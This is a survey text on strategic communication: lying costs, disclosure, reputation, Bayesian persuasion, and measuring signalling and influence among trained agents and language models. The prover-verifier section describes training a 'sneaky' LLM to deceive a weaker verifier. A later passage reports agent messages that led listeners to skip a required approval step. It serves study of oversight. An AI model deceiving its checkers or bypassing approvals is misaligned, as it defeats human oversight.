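*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives a sounder example of small costs making a difference. It adds a cost of lying to the game of the adviser and the saver. If the adviser names a share x when the best share is θ, the adviser loses an extra k(x − θ)². The cost could come from audits, the work of doctoring figures or a dislike of lying. A chance that the saver is gullible has a similar effect, because an adviser who exaggerates too much to a gullible saver gets a larger investment than even the adviser wants.

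With a bias of 1/4, a single free message conveys nothing. If k is also 1/4, Kartik's formulas give the following equilibrium:

| Best share | Adviser claims | Saver invests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Anything above about 0.275 | 1 | 0.64 |

Advisers tell the literal truth only when the best share is 0 or 1. When the best share is above 0 but below about 0.275, the adviser exaggerates a great deal, but the saver corrects for it exactly. These lies hurt the adviser and fool no one, but the adviser would do even worse by telling the truth. If the best share were 0.1 and the adviser said so, the saver would take the claim for an exaggeration and invest a share of only about 0.005.

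Advisers exaggerate, but no claim can exceed 1, so those in higher states all claim 1 and the saver can't tell them apart. Kartik proves that when no claim above the highest state is available, this group never disappears completely, however large the cost of lying, although it shrinks as k rises.

Even so, the saver's expected loss falls from 0.083 to about 0.032. The adviser's average loss also falls slightly, from 0.146 to 0.139, including the cost of lying. The equilibria Kartik studies are informative whenever the bias is at least 1/4 but below k + 1/4. At a bias of exactly 1/4, any positive cost of lying is enough to make them informative.

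The saver could also stop asking for advice and let the adviser choose the investment. The adviser would then overshoot by b every time, giving the saver a loss of b². With b = 0.1, that loss is 0.01, much better than the 0.031 from the best free message. If the adviser's cost of lying is k = 1/4, however, the saver's expected loss from listening is only about 0.0045. A moderate cost of lying can therefore make it better for the saver to keep control of the decision.

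### Claims that the listener can check

An adviser who cannot make false claims can still keep quiet. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why silence often doesn't help the adviser.

Suppose funds come in four equally common grades, from 1 to 4. The saver invests an amount equal to the grade they expect, and the adviser always wants the largest possible investment. The adviser has an audited report of the grade and can show or withhold it, but can't forge it.

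1. If every adviser kept quiet, the saver would expect a grade of 2.5. An adviser with a grade 4 fund would do better by showing the report.
2. Silence would then mean grade 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an adviser with a grade 3 fund would show the report too.
3. Silence would now mean grade 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, and an adviser with a grade 2 fund would show the report.
4. Only grade 1 is left, so the saver should treat silence as evidence of the lowest grade.

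The same reasoning applies to vague but true claims. If an adviser proves only that a fund is "at least grade 2", the saver should assume it is grade 2, because an adviser with a better fund would have proved a higher grade.

Small changes can stop this process. Suppose showing the report costs 0.6. Advisers with grade 3 and 4 funds still show it, but at the third step an adviser with a grade 2 fund would gain only 0.5 from showing it. Silence therefore still means grade 1 or 2.

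Advisers can hide bad news even more easily when the saver doubts that they have a report at all. If half of all advisers have none, whatever the grade, the saver can't assume that every silent adviser is hiding a bad one. Advisers with reports then stay silent about grades 1 and 2, and the saver expects a grade of about 2.17 after silence. The argument also depends on the saver thinking about what silence implies and knowing which way the adviser is biased. If some advisers wanted a high investment and others a low one, the saver wouldn't know whether a silent adviser was hiding a low grade or a high one.

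Kartik connects this case with cheap talk by letting the speaker stay silent at no cost and making lies costly but possible. When the conflict of interest is large, very high lying costs make speakers almost completely honest. As the costs approach zero, every speaker claims to be in the highest state and the listener learns nothing. Weak checks may therefore lead every speaker to make confident claims rather than tell the truth or stay silent.

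### Reputation, and the lie worth waiting for

A speaker who expects to be heard again has something to lose by lying, even if each message is free. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers a listener who doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can tell the truth for a while to earn trust, and then exploit that trust by lying when the gain is large enough.

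During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio operators from a Soviet spy network and kept transmitting to Moscow. It included accurate and important information, apparently so that Moscow would believe a false message at a decisive moment. The plan failed because the network's captured leader warned Moscow.

*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) tested a game of this kind with students in Paris. The game has twenty periods. In each, the speaker sees a state s, either 0 or 1, and reports it truthfully or falsely. The listener then chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and afterwards learns s. The listener earns 1 − (a − s)². One speaker in five is a computer that always tells the truth, and the rest are people with hostile payoffs, who earn (a − s)². Both payoffs count five times as much in the fifth period.

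If every hostile speaker told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period, the listener would expect a lie in that period with probability 0.8. Each hostile speaker would then earn 0.2 over the first five periods, whereas one who lied immediately would earn 3. In equilibrium, hostile speakers therefore vary the timing of their first lie, and only about 15% of them wait until the fifth period. Once the listener catches a lie, they know the speaker is hostile and ignore all later messages.

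In the experiment, 27.5% of the human speakers used the tactic. Their payoffs over the first five periods, multiplied by 100, averaged 362, compared with 297 for speakers who lied earlier. Listeners who had heard only the truth should have become more cautious in the fifth period, but on average they trusted the speaker about as much as in the fourth.

Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that most listeners reasoned too simply. Listeners learned from the instructions that human speakers lied about half the time overall. A listener who assumes that people lie half the time in every period will take four truths as strong evidence of a computer, and will put the chance of a lie in the fifth period at only 1/10. Among listeners who had heard four truths, 59% grew steadily more trusting through the fifth period, while 24% grew more trusting at first but became cautious in the fifth. The cautious group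 earned 701 on average and the trusting group 627. The trusting listeners could have guaranteed themselves 675 by always choosing 1/2.

| Version of the game | Equilibrium share of hostile speakers who wait for the fifth period | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 15% | 27.5% |
| One speaker in ten is an honest computer | 7.5% | 25% |
| The fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
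| Speakers may lie as often as they like | 15% | 28% |
| Listeners know the speakers' payoffs | 15% | 21% |
| The game ends after the fifth period | 15% | 5% |

In most versions human speakers had to lie between nine and eleven times, which would lower the first prediction slightly, to 13%. A model that assumes three quarters of the players use simple reasoning fits the first five rows reasonably well, but Ettinger and Jehiel chose that fraction to match the main version. They acknowledge they have no good explanation for the last row. Experience may also protect listeners who know what the speaker wants. In the sessions where listeners knew the payoffs, the tactic earned 386 in the first two rounds but only 285 in the last three.

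A sender who wants a reputation for honesty gives the listener accurate information while the stakes are low, but may deceive the listener when they are high, causing a large loss. A record of honesty about small matters is therefore weak evidence that a message is honest when the sender would gain unusually much by lying.

### Committing to a procedure

An adviser who could commit in advance to telling the truth would gain on average, as the game with a bias of 0.1 showed. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow ask which reporting procedure a speaker would choose if able to commit to any. Their main example has a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

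If the prosecutor could say anything for free, they would call every defendant guilty and the judge would acquit everyone. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less accurate investigation before learning the facts and committing to report its result:

1. The investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant, who make up 30% of the total.
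2. It also reports "guilty" for three sevenths of the innocent, which adds 0.7 · 3/7, or another 30%.
3. A judge who sees "guilty" knows that the defendant is guilty with probability 1/2, and convicts.
4. A judge who sees "innocent" knows that this is true, and acquits.

The prosecutor now wins 60% of cases, although the judge understands the procedure perfectly. The report carries about 0.28 bits of information but doesn't help the judge. Without it, the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With it, the judge convicts in 60% of cases, half of them correctly, and acquits in the other 40%, all correctly, so is still right 70% of the time. Commitment makes the message credible, but the party who designs the procedure can keep the whole benefit.

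The scheme can still work with some cheating. Suppose the prosecutor can secretly change the result to "guilty" in a fraction r of cases. If r is at most 3/7, they can compensate by choosing a more accurate investigation, so that no more than 3/7 of innocent defendants receive a "guilty" report in total. If r is higher, even a perfectly accurate investigation can't make up for the tampering, and the judge acquits everyone.

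### Asking a second speaker

Suppose the saver consults two advisers who both know the best share. One has a bias of +0.1 and the other of −0.1. They report at the same time, and the saver follows them if they agree. Full honesty can be an equilibrium if the saver's response to disagreement is bad enough for both advisers.

That response may have to be far from what either adviser recommends. Suppose the upward-biased adviser says 0.51 and the other says 0.50. The saver can't tell which of them misreported, and must invest either at most 0.31 or at least 0.70 to ensure that neither could have gained by misreporting. One honest mistake could therefore harm the saver far more than the conflict of interest does. Marco Battaglini criticised equilibria that depend on the beliefs needed to justify such responses in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002).

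When both advisers are biased upwards, the saver can follow the lower of their two simultaneous reports. If one adviser tells the truth, the other can't raise the investment by exaggerating. This equilibrium is fragile too, because an adviser never does worse by naming the investment they would like best than by telling the truth, and does better if the other adviser also exaggerates.

In Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), two advisers speak in turn, so the second hears the first. If both want a higher investment, the first can exaggerate a little and expect the second to go along with it. Krishna and Morgan prove that when two advisers are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better than consulting only the less biased one. Consulting two advisers with opposite biases is always better than consulting one, and if each can reply to the other, the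 listener may learn everything.

Battaglini found a more natural way to get full revelation when the state has several dimensions. Suppose the saver must decide how much to put into shares and how much into property. The first adviser wants 0.2 too much in shares but is unbiased about property, and the second wants 0.2 too much in property but is unbiased about shares. The saver asks the first only about property and the second only about shares. Whatever the saver puts into shares, the first adviser wants the property investment to be right, so a lie about property could only add to that adviser's loss, however large the biases are.

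The same idea works when the biases point in other directions, unless they lie along the same line. The listener lets each speaker influence only the trade-offs on which that speaker has no bias. Battaglini's general result assumes that the state can take any value. If the saver can invest only what they have, reports of 0.7 for property and 0.6 for shares can't both be right, and the saver again needs a response that rewards neither adviser for lying. The method also assumes that both advisers know the state and don't make a deal with each other.

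### Training a speaker whose work can be checked

Researchers have combined checks and rival speakers to train language models. In a prover-verifier game, the speaker (the prover) presents a solution to a problem, and a less capable listener (the verifier) judges whether it is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used this game to train GPT-4-family models on school mathematics. They wanted legible solutions, meaning solutions whose errors a reader could find.

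Researchers first trained a model only to reach correct answers. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate.

The alternative adds an adversary. One large model plays two roles, with an instruction that tells it which to take. As the helpful speaker, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the listener. As the sneaky speaker, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that do. The training proceeds in rounds:

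1. The listener learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from the speakers of earlier rounds.
2. The speaker trains in both roles against the new listener.
3. The next round starts again from the original models, but the listener's examples now include the latest deceptions.

Over the rounds, the sneaky speaker generally needed more training to fool the listener, and the helpful speaker solved more problems. Human checkers also judged the helpful speaker's solutions faster and more accurately as training continued. By the end, the helpful speaker solved many more problems than the original model, and its solutions were about as legible. This is encouraging because the speaker had trained against a small model, not people.

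Whether training worked depended on how much computing power had gone into the listener's initial training compared with the speaker's. Training worked when the listener's share was about a thousandth of the speaker's, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two were equal, the speaker solved problems well but was hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a speaker can predict the mistakes of a listener much like itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

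Kirchner and colleagues' evidence that their method protects against deception is weaker than their evidence that it improves legibility. They attacked the listeners with newly trained sneaky speakers and found that later listeners were harder to fool, but they couldn't test every possible attack. The training also produces a skilled deceiver. In a pilot study that they describe as potentially flawed, human checkers became worse at judging the sneaky speaker's solutions over the rounds. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct.

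Legibility also reduced accuracy on the school mathematics problems, where the helpful speaker reached about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this loss by splitting the speaker's work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so the listener can check it but keeps the answer the same. In their tests with small models, the solver alone scored 57.0%, the solver and rewriter together 56.9%, and a speaker trained in the ordinary game 22.3%.

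Dividing the work between a solver and a rewriter clearly preserved accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They note that the ordinary speaker had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. The rewriter keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so the listener still has to catch those errors.

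Other work looks beyond a single written solution. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares several ways for a limited listener to question one or more untrusted speakers, and tests them on a graph puzzle and on checking computer code. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) addresses tasks where correctness partly depends on human judgement, such as drafting a legal contract. Researchers began studying debates between rival speakers because classical proof systems don't extend to computations that consult an outside source of judgements. The paper instead analyses a single speaker and a listener who does much less computation, and both can consult that source.

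## Telling communication apart from mere correlation

Signalling costs, verification and competing speakers make a message credible, but a listener can benefit from it only by using it. Animals and trained networks can't tell us whether they use the messages they receive. A speaker's messages may correlate closely with the facts and still have no effect on any listener.

Biologists distinguish cues from signals. A predator's height can warn its prey of danger, but predators did not evolve to be tall in order to give warnings, so their height is a cue. The definition of a signal is stricter. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives a version that Thomas Scott-Phillips adapted from John Maynard Smith and David Harper. A signal affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the others' response evolved too.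 With a cue, only the response evolved for the purpose. Scott-Phillips, in *The evolution of communication*, uses the term "coercion" for the reverse case, in which only the act did, such as a push. This definition of a signal doesn't mention information, an omission that Carazo and Font want to correct in *Putting information back into biological communication*.

Cues often turn into signals. A dog has to bare its teeth before it bites, so a rival that noticed the teeth could flee in time. According to Smit, selection on both animals then turned the bared teeth into a threat display. The artificial agents in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* evolved a signal in the same way. When an agent returned to the nest happened to reveal something about where the food was. Other agents came to respond to this timing, and selection then made it a reliable signal.

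Communication may need a starting point of this kind. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, simulated agents that search a grid for food and can each switch on a light. Communication emerged only when the agents started with one of two habits, switching on their light when they were on food or moving towards lights. When they started with neither, it never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although it would have helped them.

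For artificial agents, training takes the place of natural selection. We can therefore ask whether a speaker's messages came to vary with the facts during training because the messages affected a listener, or for some other reason. A record of the messages and facts can't show which, because either cause can produce the same record.

### Measuring signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues leave history out of their definitions and look only at how agents behave now. Any statistical dependence of an agent's messages on its observations or actions counts as positive signalling. An agent shows positive listening if at least one message m from another agent satisfies

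‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0.

Here π(o, m) is the agent's policy when it observes o and hears m, 0 is an empty message, and the bars measure the distance between the resulting courses of action. An agent that reacts the same way to every non-empty message would meet this definition, regardless of what the messages meant.

Speaker consistency (SC) measures signalling as the mutual information I(m; a_S) between the speaker's message m and the speaker's own next action a_S, calculated with the same formula as for the lanterns.

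Researchers estimate the probabilities by counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. A speaker can score 0 if it reports what it has seen rather than what it is about to do, so a low score doesn't rule out signalling.

Instantaneous coordination (IC) uses the same formula with the listener's next action a_L in place of a_S. It is meant to detect listening, but it also pools all games into a single count, so it misses any listener whose response to a message depends on the situation.

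Lowe and colleagues therefore propose a third measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), which treats each game separately and changes the message on purpose:

1. Draw a new game and note what each agent observes.
2. For every message m_j in the vocabulary, read off p(m_j), the probability that the speaker would send it in this game.
3. Give m_j to the listener, leave everything else as it was, and read off the probability p(a | m_j) of each action a.
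4. Multiply the two to get p(a, m_j), and add up over all messages to get p(a).
5. Compute the mutual information for this game, Σ p(a, m_j) · log [ p(a, m_j) / ( p(a) · p(m_j) ) ].
6. Average the result over many games.

Researchers can also compare the rewards that agents earn with and without a channel. If the channel raises the reward, the agents must be using it somehow. Lowe and colleagues advise training the agents from scratch both ways. Cutting the channel after training can mislead, because a network that has always received messages may fail on an empty input even if the messages contained nothing useful. Even with separate training, the comparison can miss communication, since agents without a channel may earn just as much by settling on a convention.

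Two cases show how much the measures can differ. Suppose Susan tosses a fair coin each evening to choose between two restaurants, and truthfully tells Roberto where she is going. In the first case, Roberto ignores her and always eats at Eatery 1. Susan's message always matches where she goes, so speaker consistency is 1 bit. Changing the message would never change where Roberto eats, so her influence is 0.

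In the second case, Roberto wants Susan's company on a random half of the evenings and avoids her on the others. He always listens to her message, then goes to her restaurant or the other one depending on his mood. His destination is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two random bits, the message and the mood. Over many evenings, each of the four combinations of message and destination occurs a quarter of the time, as chance would produce, so instantaneous coordination is 0. But on any single evening, he would have gone to the other restaurant if the message had been different.

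| Case | Speaker consistency | Instantaneous coordination | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto ignores Susan | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Roberto joins or avoids her, depending on his mood | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Causal influence also has a weakness, because the second step weights each message by how likely the speaker is to send it. Susan's coin makes both messages equally likely. But the sexton of the Old North Church always hangs one lantern when the army comes by land, so only that message has any weight. The formula then gives 0, even though Revere would have acted differently on seeing two lanterns. If both messages get equal weight, the formula gives 1 bit.

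The basic version also looks only at the listener's next action. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, point out that people take in a lot of news without changing what they do next. They propose instead that a listener should act on a reliable report about something out of sight just as if the listener had seen it.

### Messages that nobody used

In 2019, most measures in use detected signalling only. Lowe and colleagues showed how misleading such measures could be by training pairs of small neural networks to play matrix games, in which a table gives each player's reward for every combination of actions. The players had separate rewards that conflicted in part. Each round had three steps:

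1. Both agents see both players' reward tables.
2. One agent, chosen at random, sends a free message. The other hears it and sends a message back.
3. Both act at the same moment, and each receives its own reward.

The agents learned by REINFORCE, a simple method that makes a choice more likely if it brought more reward than expected and less likely if it brought less. When the tables stayed the same from round to round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. They mostly settled on one action each, but cycled between actions in games where one player's gain was the other's loss.

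Lowe and colleagues then resampled every payoff in the tables each round, so that the agents would be less sure of each other's next move. This time the messages varied with the actions: in games where each agent had two actions, speaker consistency was about 0.2 nats (0.29 bits), compared with almost zero for random messages. Plots of the policies also seemed to show one agent announcing what it would do.

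They repeated the training in three versions. In the first, each agent received a random message instead of the one its partner had sent. In the second, the part of the network that chooses the message kept its random initial weights. In the third, each agent used separate networks for messages and actions.

| Training | SC, 2×2 games | SC, 4×4 games | SC, 8×8 games | Average reward, 2×2 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
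| Default | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

The scrambled version comes close to the test the biological definition requires. If a message never reaches its listener, its effect on that listener can't explain why it came to match the speaker's actions. Yet the messages matched the speaker's actions as well as they did without scrambling, and the agents earned about the same reward.

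The causal measure confirmed that few agents responded to messages, although its published values appear to include an added constant. The formula gives 0 for a listener that ignores all messages, but the reported minimum is 1.386 for 2×2 games, 1.792 for 4×4 and 2.303 for 8×8. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages, so only the excess over them appears to measure influence. In 2×2 games the average was 1.408, an excess of 0.022 nats. About 89% of 2×2 games and nearly all 8×8 games lay within 2% of their minimum.

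The match between messages and actions came from the design of the networks. In the default version, an agent's message and its action were two outputs of the same hidden layers. Training the agent to choose good actions made those layers separate situations that call for different actions. Any output computed from those layers, even with random weights, will then tend to differ between those situations. When messages and actions came from separate networks, the message output had no access to the layers trained to choose actions, and most of the consistency disappeared.

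A by-product can still be useful, as the dog's bared teeth were to its rivals. To find out why the agents didn't use this one, Lowe and colleagues trained extra networks, called probes, to predict an agent's action from what its partner could see. The probes predicted almost as well without the message as with it. Both agents could see both reward tables, which already contained most of the information the message could have provided.

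The same pattern appeared with a different learning method and agents that remembered the previous five rounds. Lowe and colleagues suspect it can arise wherever messages and actions share layers, but they don't claim that it is common. The agents in their games had little to talk about, since both knew the same facts about the rewards. The experiment therefore shows that a signalling score can mislead, but not how often it does.

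Agents that share a reward and have more to tell each other can learn to use their messages. Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report both positive signalling and positive listening in teams that communicate over a simulated radio link. However, those agents train jointly, and the training error passes back through the messages to the speaker.

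### What influence leaves open

A speaker and listener can pass both tests even when the speaker's messages harm the listener. Suppose half of all funds are good. A good fund earns the saver 1, a bad one loses the saver 1, and the adviser earns a commission of 1 on every purchase. The saver buys only when the adviser says "buy". One adviser says "buy" only about good funds, and another says it only about bad ones.

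| Measure | "Buy" for good funds only | "Buy" for bad funds only |
|---|---|---|
| Information between state and message | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Influence on the saver, with equal weight on both messages | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Adviser's average payoff | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Truth of the message under its accepted meaning | Always true | Never true |
| Saver's average payoff | +1/2 | −1/2 |

Refining the first two measures would not separate these advisers, because swapping the words "buy" and "don't buy" leaves both measures unchanged. To tell the advisers apart, we need to know what the words mean and what each party gains.

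These questions form a ladder of tests, in which each step needs evidence that the earlier ones don't supply.

| Test | Comparison | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The speaker's messages with its observations or actions | Positive signalling |
| Influence | The listener's behaviour after this message and after another one, or none | Positive listening |
| Content | The effect of this message and of a message about a different case | The listener uses information about this case |
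| Truth | The accepted meaning of the message with the actual state | The message is honest |
| Listener's payoff | The listener's payoff with and without the message, by the listener's own goals | The message is helpful |
| Speaker's payoff | The speaker's payoff with and without the message | The speaker has a reason to keep sending it |

We can test whether a message is true only if it has an accepted meaning, which the arbitrary symbols of trained agents don't have. Sobel's test for deception doesn't need an accepted meaning, but to apply it we would have to infer the listener's beliefs from how it acts after each symbol.

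With separately optimised agents, researchers also have to record the two payoffs separately. A total would hide that the second adviser gains 1/2 from talking while the saver loses 1/2. Separate payoffs can also help predict whether the adviser's influence will last. Smit argues that animal signalling is stable only if it benefits both sides, because otherwise selection favours a different response in the animal that loses. A saver who can learn from losses will likewise stop following the second adviser, even if the adviser's influence score is high at first.

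### Swapping messages between language models

Researchers have since applied tests of influence to agents that use human words. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned to hunt prey together using a small human-defined language. The researchers then put the trained agents in an empty area and inserted messages by hand, reporting prey to the north, south, east or west. The agents mostly became more likely to move in the reported direction, though the effect was less clear for "west", a direction they tended to take anyway. This is good evidence of listening, and since the area contained no prey, it also shows that the agents would follow a false report.

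Correlations alone are weaker evidence of communication. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) studies language models that send each other numbers while playing matrix games. It measures the mutual information between the listener's action and the most frequent symbol in the message, and compares it with the value obtained after shuffling whole message streams between runs. The listeners' actions depended on the messages, but not on random noise presented in the same way. The noise condition makes the finding more convincing, since a correlation within a run might otherwise arise only because both players were reacting to the same earlier moves.

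Language models create a further difficulty because almost any change to their input can alter their output. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) gave models a helper's message about a different question, which changed between 4% and 30% of their answers, depending on the model and the test. Reordering the multiple-choice options changed between 7% and 75%. Rerunning the models with the same input reproduced every answer, so the changes weren't due to chance variation. A listener can therefore pass the test of influence without using anything the speaker knows about the question.

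Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, build the necessary control into their method. They study pairs of language models in which the speaker passes on its internal numerical representations, with no text in between. The listener tries each problem with the speaker's real message, with no message, and with messages that the speaker produced for other problems. If U is the listener's accuracy in each condition, then

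U_real − U_none = (U_other − U_none) + (U_real − U_other).

The first bracket is the effect of receiving a message of the right kind but about the wrong problem, and the second is the effect of content specific to the problem being solved. The table gives both effects in percentage points for two sizes of the Qwen3 model and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and problems | Total effect of the message | Effect of a message about another problem | Effect of content about this problem |
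|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, school mathematics | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Larger model, school mathematics | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Smaller model, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Larger model, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the content of the messages helped, but the disturbance of receiving a message cancelled the benefit, so total accuracy shows no effect from the channel. In the last row, accuracy is much higher with the channel, but most of the gain remains when the message concerns a different problem. Each row covers only 40 to 100 problems, and for the larger model the estimated effects of content could easily be due to chance.

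Zhang and Emu add a condition in which the listener writes the message to itself, using the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, the smaller model did about as well with its own message as with the speaker's, so the useful content didn't have to come from another agent. On competition mathematics, the larger model did 10 points better with the speaker's message than with its own. They also find that how much a message changes the listener's predictions is a poor guide to whether it improves the answers.

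### Influence that helps and influence that harms

When a listener relies heavily on messages, good ones help it and bad ones harm it. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) shows this with models that also exchange internal representations. In a synthetic task, replacing the fact in the speaker's message changed the listener's answer in 89% of cases, and in 73% the listener chose the answer that the new fact implied. On a set of natural questions, the listener got 72.6% right without a message, 80.8% with the right message, and 46.8% with a message meant for another question. The listener was clearly using the content, which is why the wrong message lowered its accuracy by 25.8 percentage points while the right one raised it by only 8.2.

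Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, separate the two effects in ordinary conversation between language models. Each model first answers alone. One model, the listener, can then revise its answer, with or without a message from the other, the speaker. The researchers look at the pairs in which exactly one model was right at first. The table shows their results for a small model on medical exam questions.

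| What the listener receives | Wrong listener, right speaker: listener ends up right | Right listener, wrong speaker: listener stays right |
|---|---|---|
| No message, only a second look | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| The speaker's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| The speaker's answer and full reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% |

Full reasoning made the speaker more persuasive whether the speaker was right or wrong. The resulting gains and losses in accuracy almost cancelled out, and estimated accuracy over all the questions was 70.9% with full reasoning and 70.3% with no message. When told to verify messages in a structured way, listeners kept more of their right answers but accepted fewer corrections. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) similarly reruns a listener with one message changed, to test whether the original message corrected an error or reinforced one that both models shared.

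More communication does not always help, even when all the agents are working on the same task. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), giving agents a tool for messaging each other did not measurably improve teams of the two stronger models, and teams of the weakest model scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower. Most messages were progress reports to a lead agent that would receive each worker's results anyway. The listener already had most of the information, as in the matrix games of 2019.

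Whether a message helps can also depend on what the listener could have done without it. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) tests teams of language models on simulated office tasks with safety rules, such as a required approval before an action. The speakers do their work once, and the result is frozen. The listener then receives the real message, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format, and chooses one action. A program checks that action against the rules.

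In one group of tasks, the listener could already see a safe way to proceed. Teams of four broke the rules in 21.4% of risky cases with the real message, 5.0% with the placebo and 1.0% with no message. However, the real message also helped the listener finish the job when the action was allowed. In another group, only the speaker knew how to carry out a necessary check, and the real message raised the share of tasks completed safely by 74.2 percentage points over no message.

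Zhu designed the two groups to produce opposite effects, so the figures don't show how often messages help or harm in real use. Further analysis suggests that the advice itself explains much of the result. Some speakers recommended doing the check first and others told the listener to go ahead without it, and the violation rate depended strongly on which advice the listener received.

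## Rewarding agents for signalling and listening

Agents with useful things to tell each other often leave a free channel unused if each learns alone. Suppose the sexton and Revere must learn their rules by trial and error, and the army comes by land six times in ten. Without a code, Revere does best by always preparing for land. Now let the sexton drift slightly towards a code, hanging two lanterns on 55% of sea nights and 45% of land nights. Two lanterns then raise the probability of sea from 40% to only 45%, so Revere should still prepare for land. If the two percentages keep moving apart at the same rate, listening helps Revere only once the sexton hangs two lanterns on more than 60% of sea nights and fewer than 40% of land nights. Until then, the sexton's signals don't affect his reward, so he has no reason to move closer to a code.

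Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that babbling can be stable among learners because a listener that has a single best policy without messages should ignore any speaker whose messages are close enough to random. Common training methods make this worse. They give agents a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour to keep them exploring, and this bonus pushes the speaker back towards random messages. In their experience, agents often never used the channel, but those that began to use it meaningfully found at least a passable code.

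### Sending the error back through the message

Under joint optimisation, the speaker can learn to signal before the listener understands its messages. Foerster and colleagues show why with a small puzzle. The speaker sees a random bit s₁, and the listener sees a random bit s₂ and chooses an action a, which is either 1 or 2. Both agents earn +1 if s₁ + s₂ + a is even and −1 if it is odd. Before they share a code, every action and every message earns 0 on average, so a speaker that learns only from its average reward has no reason to prefer one message to another.

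If the message m is a real number that feeds into the listener's network, training can instead adjust m in proportion to

(r − Q) · ∂Q/∂m,

where r is the reward, Q is the listener's estimate of it, and ∂Q/∂m is how much that estimate changes when m rises slightly. Suppose Q starts near 0, and the listener's random initial weights happen to make it rise with m when s₂ + a is even and fall with m when s₂ + a is odd. When s₁ = 0, the even games earn +1, so the estimate was too low and the correction raises m. The odd games earn −1, so the estimate was too high, and raising m is again what corrects it. When s₁ = 1, both corrections lower m. The speaker thus begins to send higher numbers for 0 than for 1 before the listener knows what to do with them.

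Foerster and colleagues tested both kinds of learning on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch, their only means of communication. That prisoner may announce that everyone has been in the room, which frees them all if it is true and dooms them all if it is false. With three prisoners, every method found the best strategy within 5,000 games. With four, agents that learned independently did no better than agents that could not communicate. Passing errors through the channel worked best when the agents also shared one network. This method required adding noise to the messages, which forced their numerical values into two well-separated groups that still worked as "on" and "off" after training.

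The speaker trains on the listener's error, so it learns to send whatever improves the listener's predictions and choices. This is harmless when they share a reward. If an adviser and a saver with separate payoffs trained this way, the adviser would learn to send messages that serve the saver, regardless of its own commission. The saver would like this, but the adviser's owner would have to let the saver's training change the adviser's network.

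### Paying for influence

When the agents train separately, one remedy is to pay the speaker for getting a reaction. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid speakers for the causal influence that the previous section described. That measure averages over all the messages a speaker might send, while the reward scores only the message m that it did send:

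c = Σ p(a | m) · log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ].

Here p(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after m, p(a) is the average of that probability over the messages the speaker might have sent, and the sum is over all actions. If there are several listeners, their contributions are summed. The part of the speaker's network that chooses messages learns from αe + βc, where e is the speaker's ordinary reward and α and β are weights. The part that chooses actions learns only from e.

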